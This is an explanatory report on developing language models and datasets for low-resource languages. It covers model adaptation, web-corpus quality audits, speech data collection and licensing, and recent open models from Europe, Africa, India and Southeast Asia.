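After continued pretraining, the team fine-tunes the model for a task or to follow instructions. Many teams prefer to start from a base model, because raw text looks very different from the conversations used to tune a chat model. Continued pretraining on raw text may damage a chat model's ability to follow instructions, as *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) explains.

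The same paper describes two ways around this. Shadow-FT trains the base model and applies the resulting changes to the chat model, which works because the two have very similar weights. Chat Vector does the reverse and adds the difference between the original models to the adapted one:

adapted chat model = adapted base model + (original chat model − original base model)

Both methods require the weights of both versions, so a developer who publishes only the chat model rules them out.

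In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) found that adapting a chat model can work better than adapting a base model. They made 17 Basque versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, varying the starting model and training data. Versions that started from the chat model did better on standard tests and in 12,890 judgments by 1,680 Basque speakers, who compared the models' answers. A larger version with 70 billion parameters averaged 77.5% on the Basque tests, up from 68.1% before adaptation and not far below GPT-4o's 81.5%.

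Sainz and colleagues got their best results by training on Basque text and instructions at the same time. When they left out the instructions, human judges rated the versions built from a chat model clearly lower, which suggests that training on raw text alone had damaged them somewhat. The instructions didn't have to be in Basque, and the team generated them with the original chat model. The chat-based versions also lost some ability in English and Spanish, which many Basque speakers would notice.

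Adapting the chat model instead of the base model preserved more of the chat model's safety training. In Basque, the small model gave unsafe answers to 24% of dangerous requests when adapted from the chat model and 44% when adapted from the base model. However, adapting the chat model raised its rate in English from 4% to 16%. All the rates are multiples of 4%, so the test probably had only about 25 dangerous requests, and each difference would amount to only a handful of answers.

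### What a paid interface allows

Of these steps, a company's paid interface usually offers only fine-tuning, so adding tokens and continuing pretraining require access to the weights. Fine-tuning may be enough if the closed model already handles the language well, but it doesn't change the vocabulary, so the tokenization penalty still applies to every message.

Testing is also easier with the weights. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities a model gives to several possible answers. Sainz and colleagues could not get these probabilities from the closed models in their comparison, so they left out the benchmarks that depend on them. A team with the weights can run all of these benchmarks to find out what its adapted model has forgotten.

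### Small models trained from scratch

All this effort assumes that a large model from elsewhere is a good starting point. In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) tested the alternative by training 1,154 small models from scratch, each on one of 350 languages. The largest had 125 million parameters and trained on at most the equivalent of a gigabyte of English text. Training all of them took less than 1/1,900 of the computation used for GPT-3.

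They compared these models with much larger multilingual ones, including Meta's XGLM, with 4.5 billion parameters, and MaLA-500, an adaptation of Llama 2 to more than 500 languages. To allow for different tokenizers, they measured the probability each model gave to the whole second half of a sentence, given the first half. The table shows the average log-perplexity, which is −ln of that probability, for 100 languages that all the models cover. Lower is better. The bigram model is a simple baseline that predicts each token from only the one before it.

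| Text available to Goldfish | Languages | Goldfish | Bigram | XGLM 4.5B | MaLA-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 MB | 73 | 76.9 | 112.3 | 78.6 | 84.7 |
| 100 MB | 22 | 102.7 | 132.6 | 143.9 | 121.7 |
| 5 or 10 MB | 5 | 130.5 | 148.3 | 183.1 | 135.0 |

The small Goldfish models had the lowest average in every row, and their lead over XGLM was largest for languages with little text. In the lower two rows, XGLM did worse than the bigram model. A version of BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters did worse than the bigram model in 20 of 46 languages. XGLM was trained on more than 7,000 times as much Norwegian as Quechua, although Quechua has more native speakers. The larger version of XGLM, which covers only 30 fairly well-resourced languages, beat Goldfish in 28 of them.

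Goldfish also picked the grammatical sentence from a pair more often than several newer multilingual models, though it only narrowly beat the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (78.8% to 78.0%). On a four-choice reading test, however, Goldfish scored 28.2%, barely better than guessing. The small multilingual models did no better, so we can't tell from this test whether large ones would. Chang and colleagues suggest that patterns of reasoning may carry over between languages more easily than grammar does.

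This comparison is strong evidence against relying on an unmodified multilingual model for a small language. It is weaker evidence about adaptation, because it included only one adapted model, MaLA-500, which had to divide its capacity among hundreds of languages.

In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and computer code, then continued its pretraining separately in each of twelve languages, including Swahili, Zulu and Shona. With 180 million parameters, the adapted models matched or beat multilingual models more than 22 times their size on grammar in most of the languages, although every multilingual model was better in English. Enlarging the model to 572 million parameters and training it on more English before adaptation helped further, especially with longer passages. Training on all twelve languages together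 usually gave worse grammar than adapting to one, but it consistently helped Northern Sámi, which had the least text.

Longpre and colleagues compared adapting a multilingual checkpoint with training from scratch. The adapted model was better at first, and the model trained from scratch overtook it only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. FineWeb-2 has about 200 million tokens of Zulu, so a team would have to repeat them more than 700 times to reach even the lower figure. Adapting a model is therefore the better use of a small budget for nearly every low-resource language.

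Adaptation can also be fairly cheap. All the training that Glocker and colleagues did, including their English models, took 17,258 processor-hours on Nvidia chips from 2020. That would cost about $35,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour, compared with at least $2 million for BLOOM. These models are good at grammar, but a Basque assistant close to GPT-4o took a model more than 100 times as large, which Sainz and colleagues could use only because Meta had published the weights.

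## Where the data come from and who controls them

Adapting a published model to a new language requires text or speech in that language. Most text comes from the web, where software can collect it cheaply but makes many mistakes in small languages. Speakers can also write or record new data, which costs more but gives them some chance to decide who may use it.

### From web crawl to training text

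Many open text collections start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe the usual steps in *FineWeb2*. They took 96 snapshots of the archive, from 2013 to 2024, dropped pages from adult sites on a blocklist, and extracted the text from each page's code. They then identified the language of each document, removed duplicates and filtered out pages that looked like junk. The last three steps each work less well for small languages.

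Language identification has to be fast, so the usual tools look at short sequences of characters. A tool can be very accurate and still fail on a small language that is related to a large one. Suppose that the large language has 10 million pages in the crawl and the small one has 1,000, and that the tool mislabels 0.1% of the large language's pages as the small one. The small language's corpus will then contain 10,000 wrong pages and at most 1,000 right ones, so more than 90% of it will be wrong. Penedo and colleagues found that such contamination sometimes exceeded 90% in practice. If the tool has no label for a language, that language's pages end up under another label or disappear.

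To remove duplicates, Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, a method for finding documents that are nearly the same. It compares the five-word sequences in two documents by means of short numerical fingerprints. If s is the share of all their distinct sequences that occur in both, the chance that the method flags the pair is:

1 − (1 − s^8)^14

That is about 5% when s is 0.5, 56% when it is 0.7 and 99% when it is 0.85. The method requires text to be split into words, but some scripts don't mark where words begin and end. Penedo and colleagues had no word splitter for most languages, so for each of these they used the one for the closest related language that had one.

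Filtering relies on rules of thumb, such as the average length of a word or how often a page repeats itself. Limits chosen for English don't fit every language, since German words are longer and Chinese words are shorter. One common rule keeps a page only if it contains at least two very frequent words, such as "the". Penedo and colleagues compiled the lists of frequent words automatically, partly from Wikipedia. For some languages the lists contained many English words because much of the Wikipedia in that language was in English.

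### The 2021 audit

For years, few people looked at the collected text. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to read samples from five large public collections. For each language they examined, a volunteer labeled up to 100 random lines as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all. Three of the collections contained sentence pairs that software had matched across languages, and for these the volunteers also checked whether the two sentences meant the same thing.

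| Collection | Language samples | Correct, each language counted equally | Correct, weighted by size | Samples less than half correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCAligned (pairs) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| WikiMatrix (pairs) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| ParaCrawl (pairs) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| mC4 (single language) | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |
| OSCAR (single language) | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |

Less than half the text was usable in 87 of the 205 samples, and 15 contained no correct sentences. Much of the "Shona" in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. Wolof and Fula were among the African languages with the worst data.

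The fourth column helps explain why nobody had complained much. More than 63% of the sentences in mC4 are in its eight largest languages, and the data for all eight were nearly perfect. Developers also tested their collections mostly on large languages.

The percentages are rough. Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately included the smallest languages, so the averages don't describe the collections as a whole. One person rated each sentence, often without speaking the language. On a subset of CCAligned, non-speakers agreed with speakers about whether a line was usable 79% of the time. The volunteers were told to be lenient, so the true quality would be lower than reported. The finding about the worst corpora is more solid, because if 3% of a corpus were correct, a sample of 100 lines would have only about a 5% chance of containing no correct lines.

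Kreutzer and colleagues tried cleaning the bad parts of CCAligned with a more accurate language identifier. The share of the Lingala corpus that was actually in Lingala rose from 8% to 80%, but half of the good sentences were lost, and the corpus shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000. They recommended that anyone releasing or using a corpus first read 100 lines of it, which can take a few minutes. They also warned of "representation washing", in which a long list of supported languages makes progress look greater than it is.

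### What newer collections do differently

FineWeb2 uses a language identifier that covers 1,880 languages, compared with 107 for the one behind mC4. It also sets a separate confidence threshold for each language, whereas mC4 dropped every page scored below 0.7. The threshold is the language's median score minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. In tests on Swahili, a threshold of about 0.3 worked best, although it removed almost 65% of the data.

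Penedo and colleagues chose these settings by training models. They trained 207 small ones in nine languages just to compare filtering rules, and kept the rules that gave the best scores. For small languages, they also listed words that are common in one language and rare in all others, then measured how many documents contained none of them. By this measure, more than 10% of the documents were suspect in about a third of the languages, and the team used the lists to clean the data for those languages.

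Models trained on FineWeb2 outperformed those trained on earlier multilingual collections in 11 of 14 languages. The 14 include Swahili and Telugu, but none has as little text as Wolof, so the tests show little about such languages. Collections that experts built by hand for a single language sometimes produced better models than FineWeb2.

A better pipeline can't collect text that people haven't put online. The FineWeb2 dataset covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but 642 have 100 or fewer documents and only 203 have at least 10,000. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

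### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

Wikipedia matters a great deal for small languages, and researchers have usually treated it as clean. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues tested this in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) by applying web-style cleaning to every edition except English. They deleted characters from scripts that don't belong to the language, then exact and near duplicates. The cleaning removed about 29% of articles and 12% of characters.

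Bots had written many of the deleted articles. In the Wikipedia edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, they wrote an estimated 99% of the 6.1 million articles, and the search for near duplicates removed 80% of the edition. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles as exact duplicates, many of which contained only the word for "Reference". But 113 of the languages with the fewest resources had Wikipedias in the best of four quality groups, probably because volunteers look after them.

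Cleaning mostly did not harm models, and it often helped those trained on poor editions. Tatariya and colleagues trained small models on 50 editions, before and after cleaning, and tested them on sorting texts by topic. The Cebuano model improved by 12 points. The model for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, got 12 points worse because the edition had only 13,000 articles and cleaning removed more than half of them. When they instead adapted an existing multilingual model to Acehnese, the version trained on cleaned text scored 8 points higher. Strict cleaning is apparently less risky when a model has already been trained on other languages.

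This cleaning doesn't catch machine translations that look fluent and aren't duplicates but are wrong. Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. A translation system trained on little text makes mistakes, and when someone pastes its output into Wikipedia, the next developer can end up training on those mistakes.

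Wikipedia also affects data from the rest of the web. Penedo and colleagues used it to set some of FineWeb2's filters, so where a language's Wikipedia is poor, similarly poor web text may pass more easily. Most language identifiers that cover enough languages to check Wikipedia were trained on it, so Tatariya and colleagues filtered by script instead. Labeling mistakes can also spread from Wikipedia. Its Alemannic edition uses the code "als", which officially means Tosk Albanian, so OSCAR's text under that code is labeled Albanian but is in Alemannic, a group of German dialects.

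Each link in this loop is well supported, but how much damage the whole loop does is less clear. The 40% to 60% figure is an estimate by volunteers, and none of these experiments tracked errors from one model through Wikipedia into the next. Some machine-translated text may still be useful for training. The risk is greatest where Wikipedia makes up most of the available text and few speakers have time to correct it.

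### Collecting data from speakers

In some places, good text is scarce. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue et al., 2026) reports that more than 80% of people in Senegal speak Wolof, but that generations of them went to school only in French. Few follow the official spelling, so their spelling on social media is inconsistent. Others write Wolof in an Arabic-based script that is rare online. Recording speech avoids much of this problem until the recordings have to be transcribed.

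Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers working on African languages, tried to involve speakers in the whole process. In the method its members described in 2020, translators, editors and programmers, some with no formal training in the field, gathered and translated text, trained translation models and judged the output. They produced benchmarks for more than 30 languages. Many of the people who wrote the 2021 audit also belonged to Masakhane, which may be why they asked speakers to read the data.

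African Next Voices is a larger and more conventional project. It recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025), who helped lead it, say most of the money came from the Gates Foundation and some from Meta. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports that the Gates grant was $2.2 million.

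*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kenyan part, about 3,000 hours of speech in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali from some 4,700 people. Local organizers, often respected members of the community, recruited the speakers, who recorded themselves with a phone app. In about a quarter of the recordings, people read sentences aloud. In the rest, they talked for up to 90 seconds about a question or picture, and farming and food were the most common subject.

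| Who | Pay |
| --- | --- |
| Speakers | $16 per accepted hour of recording |
| People who wrote or translated sentences for reading | $0.08 per sentence |
| Transcribers | $38 per hour |
| Reviewers of transcripts | $27 per hour of review |

The rates were above Kenya's minimum wage, but an accepted hour takes longer than an hour to record. In pilot trials, an hour of raw audio held about 350 read sentences, while an accepted hour needed 800 to 1,000. Readers therefore had to record for two or three hours to earn $16, or roughly $6 to $7 an hour. Paying speakers the full rate for all 3,000 hours would have cost about $48,000, so most of the money must have gone to other work, such as transcription, checking and travel.

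The app measured background noise before it accepted a recording. Native speakers then listened to each recording, and senior reviewers checked their decisions. They rejected up to 5% of the read recordings and 6% to 17% of the spontaneous ones, mostly for poor sound. Transcribers marked words borrowed from other languages, and a second person verified a tenth of all transcripts for use in testing. When Wanzare and colleagues described the collection, only 60% of the spontaneous Dholuo had transcripts, compared with all of the Somali and Maasai.

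All participants gave consent in the app, though some were uneasy about sharing their ID and phone numbers or doubted that the project would pay them. The app didn't work well on older, cheaper phones, and 64% of the speakers had tertiary education. A speech recognizer trained on these recordings may therefore work less well for older or less educated farmers, who are among its intended users.

For *Swivuriso*, a South African team (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) recruited about 2,350 speakers of seven languages and checked their IDs and faces to prevent fraud. Each person signed a contract and recorded about an hour of speech, usually at home. Teams of native speakers wrote the questions directly in each language to avoid translated phrasing. The sentences for reading came from sources such as a farming magazine, a government newspaper and Wikipedia, and some of the problems with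 web text carried over. In one Zulu item, the text was in English, and the speaker translated parts of it while reading.

The collection has too few recordings to replace web text for pretraining. Even at 75 words each, the highest median length for any of the languages, its 59,115 Zulu clips would contain about 4.4 million words, a small fraction of the Zulu text in FineWeb2. The recordings are more valuable for speech recognition and for testing, where even a small amount of reliable data is useful.

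### Who may use the data

Both teams released their recordings under CC BY 4.0, a license that requires little more than credit. A large company can therefore train a closed model on them and sell it to the same speakers, using far more computing power than the universities that collected the recordings have. The speakers may get a better product, but they have no share in the income and no say in how it works.

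Both teams also published rules against some uses, such as surveillance in Kenya and voice cloning in South Africa. These rules may be hard to enforce, since CC BY 4.0 doesn't allow people who pass the data on to add restrictions. Marivate and colleagues say they chose the license for openness, but they also criticize it, arguing that a uniform license can undermine a community's control over material its members supplied.

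Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, holds its Māori recordings under the Kaitiakitanga License, named after a Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. It decides who may use them and expects the benefits to return to Māori. It has also built its own speech recognition, so it doesn't depend on an outside company to make the recordings useful. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI*, a review that also covers Irish, Guaraní and Inuktitut, discusses such efforts in terms of Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves.

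Two African licenses are designed to preserve more openness. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License sets different terms for users in Africa and other developing countries than for users elsewhere, who can be asked to share the benefits. People who adapt the data must share the result within the region. The Esethu License charges for some uses, and the income funds more data and local jobs. Its first dataset has only nine hours of speech from eight people, so it is too early to say whether the license will raise much money.

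Restrictive licenses can also burden the people they aim to help. Marivate and colleagues note that researchers in poorer countries often struggle to access restricted datasets. A student in Dakar may give up if she has to write to five guardians, while a large company can have its lawyers do it or pay for its own recordings. Special terms for Africa reduce this problem for her but not for a small nonprofit in Europe that works with Wolof-speaking migrants. Restrictions also make datasets harder to combine, because a model trained on several has to satisfy all their licenses.

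If no firm expects enough revenue from a language to negotiate for its data, a restrictive license brings the community no money and may delay any product. The case for restriction is stronger where there is commercial demand or where, as with Te Hiku, the community can build its own tools. It is also stronger for sacred stories or voices that someone could clone, because the main concern there isn't money.

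### The Gates Foundation's coalition

On September 21, 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 organizations that aims, within five years, to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in current models to use AI "in their own language and voice" (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia and the OpenAI Foundation, as well as Masakhane, Senegal's telecommunications ministry and AI4Bharat, a research group in India that builds open language technology.

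The members of the Gates Foundation's coalition agreed to work together in four areas: shared data under open licenses, benchmarks to measure progress, working models and applications, and safe use that respects privacy, consent and data sovereignty. The announcement gives no amount of money, data or computing power that any signatory must contribute. According to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), a secretariat will track what each member has promised, and the foundation may "nudge" partners to fill gaps. The members still have to agree on how to govern the coalition. They also have to decide what counts as being able to use AI in a language, so that people can tell whether the coalition has reached 3.4 billion people.

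The Gates Foundation's commitment, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, promises to "make non-proprietary data open to every builder", which leaves companies free to keep their own data closed. It doesn't name a license. Respect for data sovereignty could mean that a community keeps its recordings out of the shared collection or allows only some uses. The commitment says that value should flow back to communities through local ownership and support for local research, but doesn't explain how this would work if anyone can take the data.

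In May 2026, Dastin reported for Reuters that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation planned to support the collection and labeling of African-language data and release the data publicly so that other companies could use it. A foundation director said this was partly because governments feared depending on one company's products. Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech in every district of India, over sixteen times as much as African Next Voices.

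The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026), one of the signatories, has called on the others to help: developers by testing their systems in low-resource languages, funders by treating language as basic infrastructure, and platforms by opening access so that smaller organizations can build on the results. The commitment covers benchmarks and open data in general terms, but companies still decide whether to publish their scores and data.

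## Open language models

Members of the Gates Foundation's coalition want people to be able to use AI in their own languages, which usually requires a language model. Developers can train a small encoder, which sorts and finds text but doesn't write it. They can also train a generator from scratch, as BigScience did with BLOOM, or adapt one that somebody else has published. AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, started with an encoder in 2020.

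### Encoders for classification and search

An encoder such as BERT turns a passage into a vector. To classify text, developers add a small final layer and fine-tune the model on labeled examples, such as complaints sorted by government department. To build a search engine, they compute a vector for each document in advance, compute another for the user's query, and return the documents whose vectors are closest to it. A farmer who types "field destroyed by flood" in Marathi can then find a page about crop insurance, even if the query and the page have no words in common. With a good multilingual encoder, the page could be in Hindi. An encoder with a few hundred million parameters can do all this on an ordinary computer.

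AI4Bharat's first step was to collect text. Kakwani, Kunchukuttan and colleagues (2020), in *IndicNLPSuite*, described IndicCorp, a collection of about 8.9 billion tokens in 11 Indian languages and English, mostly from news sites. Hindi had 1.84 billion tokens and Assamese 37 million, a fiftieth as many. They used IndicCorp to train IndicBERT, which reuses the same weights in each of its layers and so has only about 33 million parameters, roughly an eighth as many as the smaller version of XLM-R. They published the corpus, the model and a set of tests called IndicGLUE, on which they compared IndicBERT with XLM-R and multilingual BERT (mBERT):

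| IndicGLUE test | mBERT | XLM-R | IndicBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose an article's headline | 89.6 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| Choose the title of a Wikipedia section | 73.7 | 66.3 | 73.3 |
| Fill in a missing name | 39.2 | 28.0 | 41.9 |
| Sort articles by topic | 90.6 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Mark names of people, places and organizations | 73.2 | 65.9 | 64.5 |
| Find the translation of a sentence | 21.5 | 13.7 | 27.1 |
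| Average | 64.6 | 61.1 | 66.7 |

IndicBERT had the best average score despite its small size, but it was nearly nine points behind mBERT at marking names. The headline and topic tests were too easy to separate the better models, though they have the advantage of using text written by Indian journalists. For the headline test, the team paired each article with its own headline and some wrong ones.

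In *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind*, Doddapaneni, Aralikatte and colleagues (2023) enlarged IndicCorp to 20.9 billion tokens in 24 languages. English and Hindi supplied about 60% of the tokens, while Bodo, a language of northeastern India, had only 2.5 million. IndicBERT v2 has 278 million parameters and abandons the compact design of the first version.

They also built a harder benchmark, IndicXTREME, with nine tasks in 20 languages. It has 105 human-checked test sets, 52 of them new, and much of it tests zero-shot transfer. IndicBERT v2 scored two points higher than a strong earlier model, averaged over tasks and languages. That is a small gain for more than twice the text, although the new version also covers 12 languages that its predecessor lacked.

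### Generators trained from scratch

BLOOM, from 2022, is still a useful reference point because BigScience documented it thoroughly. Training used 384 Nvidia A100 processors for about three and a half months, or 1.08 million processor-hours. The model was trained on 366 billion tokens, about 30% of them English. That is only two tokens per parameter, and research that DeepMind published while BLOOM was training recommended about twenty. BLOOM was therefore much too large for its training data, which may help explain why even a smaller version did worse than a bigram model in 20 of its 46 languages.

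Later projects trained smaller models on far more text. Apertus, the Swiss release that Mozilla gave as an example of a fully open model, has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them not English, using up to 4,096 processors of the Swiss national supercomputing center. They published the weights, checkpoints, training code and data preparation scripts. They excluded from the training data pages whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even when the request came after the page was collected.

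The training text for Apertus covers more than 1,800 languages, but much of the non-English text came from FineWeb2, which has 100 documents or fewer for hundreds of languages. On XCOPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects in 11 languages including Swahili, Tamil and Quechua, the larger Apertus model scored 69.8% and Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 66.7%. Guessing would give 50%. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense in English, Llama scored 79.4% and Apertus 73.3%.

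*EuroLLM-9B* (2025) describes a model trained from scratch for the 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others. The model's developers released the base model, a version tuned to follow instructions, and the filter they used to select multilingual text. The University of Edinburgh has since announced a version with 22 billion parameters.

OpenEuroLLM, a separate consortium, released Prelude 9B on December 3, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model*, lists the weights, training data, code, logs, test results and checkpoints among the published material, so the consortium has kept the promise it made during training. Faisal counts 35 languages, while OpenEuroLLM's model card lists 36, including English.

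About 80% of the 10 trillion tokens used to train Prelude, a European model, are English, mathematics and computer code. The remaining 20% is still about 2 trillion tokens, more than five times BLOOM's entire training data. Before choosing this mixture, the consortium trained a range of models with 2 billion parameters, each on 4 trillion tokens, to find the best share for each language (OpenEuroLLM, 2026).

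Covering so many languages also requires more parameters. Prelude has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and stores 4,096 numbers per token for input and another 4,096 for output. These make up 2.15 billion parameters, nearly a quarter of the total. A model with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would need a fifth as many of these parameters, but would split Estonian or Maltese words into more pieces.

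The consortium reports that Prelude is among the strongest open models it tested on three multilingual benchmarks and is broadly competitive in English with fully open models of similar size. Prelude is a base model with no training in following instructions or refusing dangerous requests, so a team that wants a chatbot has to add that training.

### MORENA and other African models

Vambo AI, a South African startup founded in 2023, trained MORENA, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters and open weights. It covers English, French and 12 African languages: Shona, Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu, Xhosa, Kinyarwanda, Tswana, Afrikaans, Ndebele and Nigerian Pidgin. Udinmwen (2026) covered the model for TechRadar on September 23 in *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals*, and it drew wider attention in October.

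Training took about 22,000 A100-hours, worth around $40,000, according to 葉 (2026), in *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益*, a Taiwanese summary of the TechRadar report. Vambo tested MORENA against 25 other models by measuring bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(correct token)

B is the length of the text in bytes. Unlike perplexity, this measure allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers, since a text has the same number of bytes however a model splits it. Lower is better, and MORENA had the best score, 1.408. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so a compression program built on MORENA could shrink these texts to about 18% of their size.

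MORENA outperformed a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, which needs about 11 times as much computation. Part of the advantage comes from the tokenizer, because Gemma 3 uses 1.39 times as many tokens as MORENA for the same African text, and Llama 3.2 uses 1.53 times as many. Vambo also made two smaller versions, one for tasks such as keyboard suggestions, and a separate version that runs offline on a laptop.

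All these results come from Vambo, and one of its claims looks doubtful. Co-founder Isheanesu Misi called MORENA the largest open African model trained from scratch and more than three times the size of the next largest, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). But *Aura-2B*, also trained from scratch, has 1.8 billion parameters and covers 37 African languages. Misi may have meant only models from African companies.

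Aura-2B covers Wolof, which MORENA does not. Its developers trained it on a "temperature-balanced" mixture of FineWeb2, which gives languages with little text a larger share than they would otherwise get. Each language's share is proportional to n^(1/T), where n is the amount of text it has and T is the temperature. If Swahili has 100 times as much text as Wolof, the model trains on 100 times as much Swahili at a temperature of 1, but only 10 times as much at a temperature of 2. At the higher temperature, the model trains on each Wolof document ten times as often as each Swahili one, and it starts to memorize text that is repeated too often.

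Training from scratch can cost even less. *KW5-Lite* describes a Swahili model with 109.5 million parameters, trained on 2.1 billion tokens using a single Nvidia T4, a cheap and slow processor by current standards. A model of that size can complete Swahili sentences but is unlikely to be able to answer difficult questions.

### Which of India's new models are open

The Indian government pays for much of the computing behind new Indian models through the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (more than $1 billion). Ministers and officials present these models as national achievements, but not all of the models are open.

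Chariot-1, from a startup in Noida, shows why it is worth checking whether a model is open. It covers English and ten Indian languages, and Faisal (2026), in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*, gives its sizes as 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters. The official statement, as reported in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), uses "open-source" only for IndicShift, a tool for preparing text. Neither report mentions a license for the models or a place to download them, so there is no sign yet that Chariot-1 has open weights, and other developers cannot plan on adapting it.

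IndicShift may prove more useful to them than the models. Most Indian scripts share an ancestor and have matching letters. Hindi and Bengali, for instance, each have their own character for the syllable "ka". IndicShift replaces 1,012 characters from 12 scripts with 350 shared letters, so a model can apply what it learned from a word in one script to the same word in another. Chariot's team reports up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's GPT tokenizer, and scores 5% to 8% better on Indian languages for the same computation.

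The startup Sarvam did publish the weights of its models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which CIOL reports are under the Apache 2.0 license. They came out earlier in 2026, so Chariot-1 is not India's first, contrary to Faisal's headline. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*, an assessment of the government program, lists both Sarvam models as open source. It reports that the smaller one covers 22 Indian languages, as does Param2, a model with 17 billion parameters from a consortium led by IIT Bombay. It also reports that the larger Sarvam model scored 90.6 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 98.6 on Math500. Both tests are in English, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the model works in Tamil.

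EKA-1, which the startup Soket published in November 2026, also covers all 22 of India's officially listed languages. Soket's chief executive said it was suited to banking, financial services and cybersecurity. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) describes it as open but doesn't give a license, so companies that plan to build on it should read the license first.

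### Adapting someone else's weights

When AI4Bharat moved from encoders to generators, it took the cheaper route of adapting an existing model. Sarvam had started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta had published. It extended the model's vocabulary, continued its pretraining on Hindi, and released the result as OpenHathi. AI4Bharat then fine-tuned OpenHathi on instructions paired with Hindi answers to make Airavata, a Hindi assistant released in January 2024 (Gala, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2024).

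Few pairs of instructions and answers existed in Hindi, so the AI4Bharat team translated most of them from English with its own translation software. The team avoided answers written by commercial chatbots, because the companies' terms could have restricted use of the data. Airavata did better than OpenHathi on most of the Hindi tests, so the instructions helped. Its knowledge of the world still came mainly from Llama 2, which Meta had trained almost entirely on English. Airavata is outdated now, but the team published its model, instructions and tests. It also planned to extend the method to all 22 of India's scheduled languages.

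AI Singapore, a national research program, trained the first version of SEA-LION, a 7-billion-parameter model for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch on 980 billion tokens. About 58% of the text was English, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese together made up about 1%, even after the team had repeated the text in those languages four times. Training took 256 A100 processors 22 days, or about 135,000 processor-hours.

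For later versions, AI Singapore adapted models from Google and Meta instead. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes continuing the pretraining of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 200 billion tokens, 55% in Southeast Asian languages, 25% in English and 20% in computer code. The run took about ten days on 64 of Nvidia's faster H100 processors, or roughly 15,000 processor-hours. The adapted chat model beat Google's original on a set of Southeast Asian tests. AI Singapore got a larger and better model with a fraction of the computation, but Gemma comes with Google's license, and Google decides when to publish the next version.

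The Indonesian company GoTo, which runs the Gojek ride service, built on SEA-LION in turn. GoTo says it made its models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters by continuing to pretrain SEA-LION models on mostly Indonesian text. One of them, with 9 billion parameters, is derived from Gemma 2 and keeps its tokenizer, according to NVIDIA's *Gemma2 9B CPT Sahabat-AI v1 Instruct Overview*. Keeping the tokenizer is less of a handicap than it would be in Hindi or Amharic because people usually write Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese in the Latin alphabet. The last two steps, instruction tuning and alignment, took about six hours on eight H100s, according to NVIDIA's *gotocompany / gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct*. That is about 48 GPU-hours, or roughly $100, not counting the continued pretraining.

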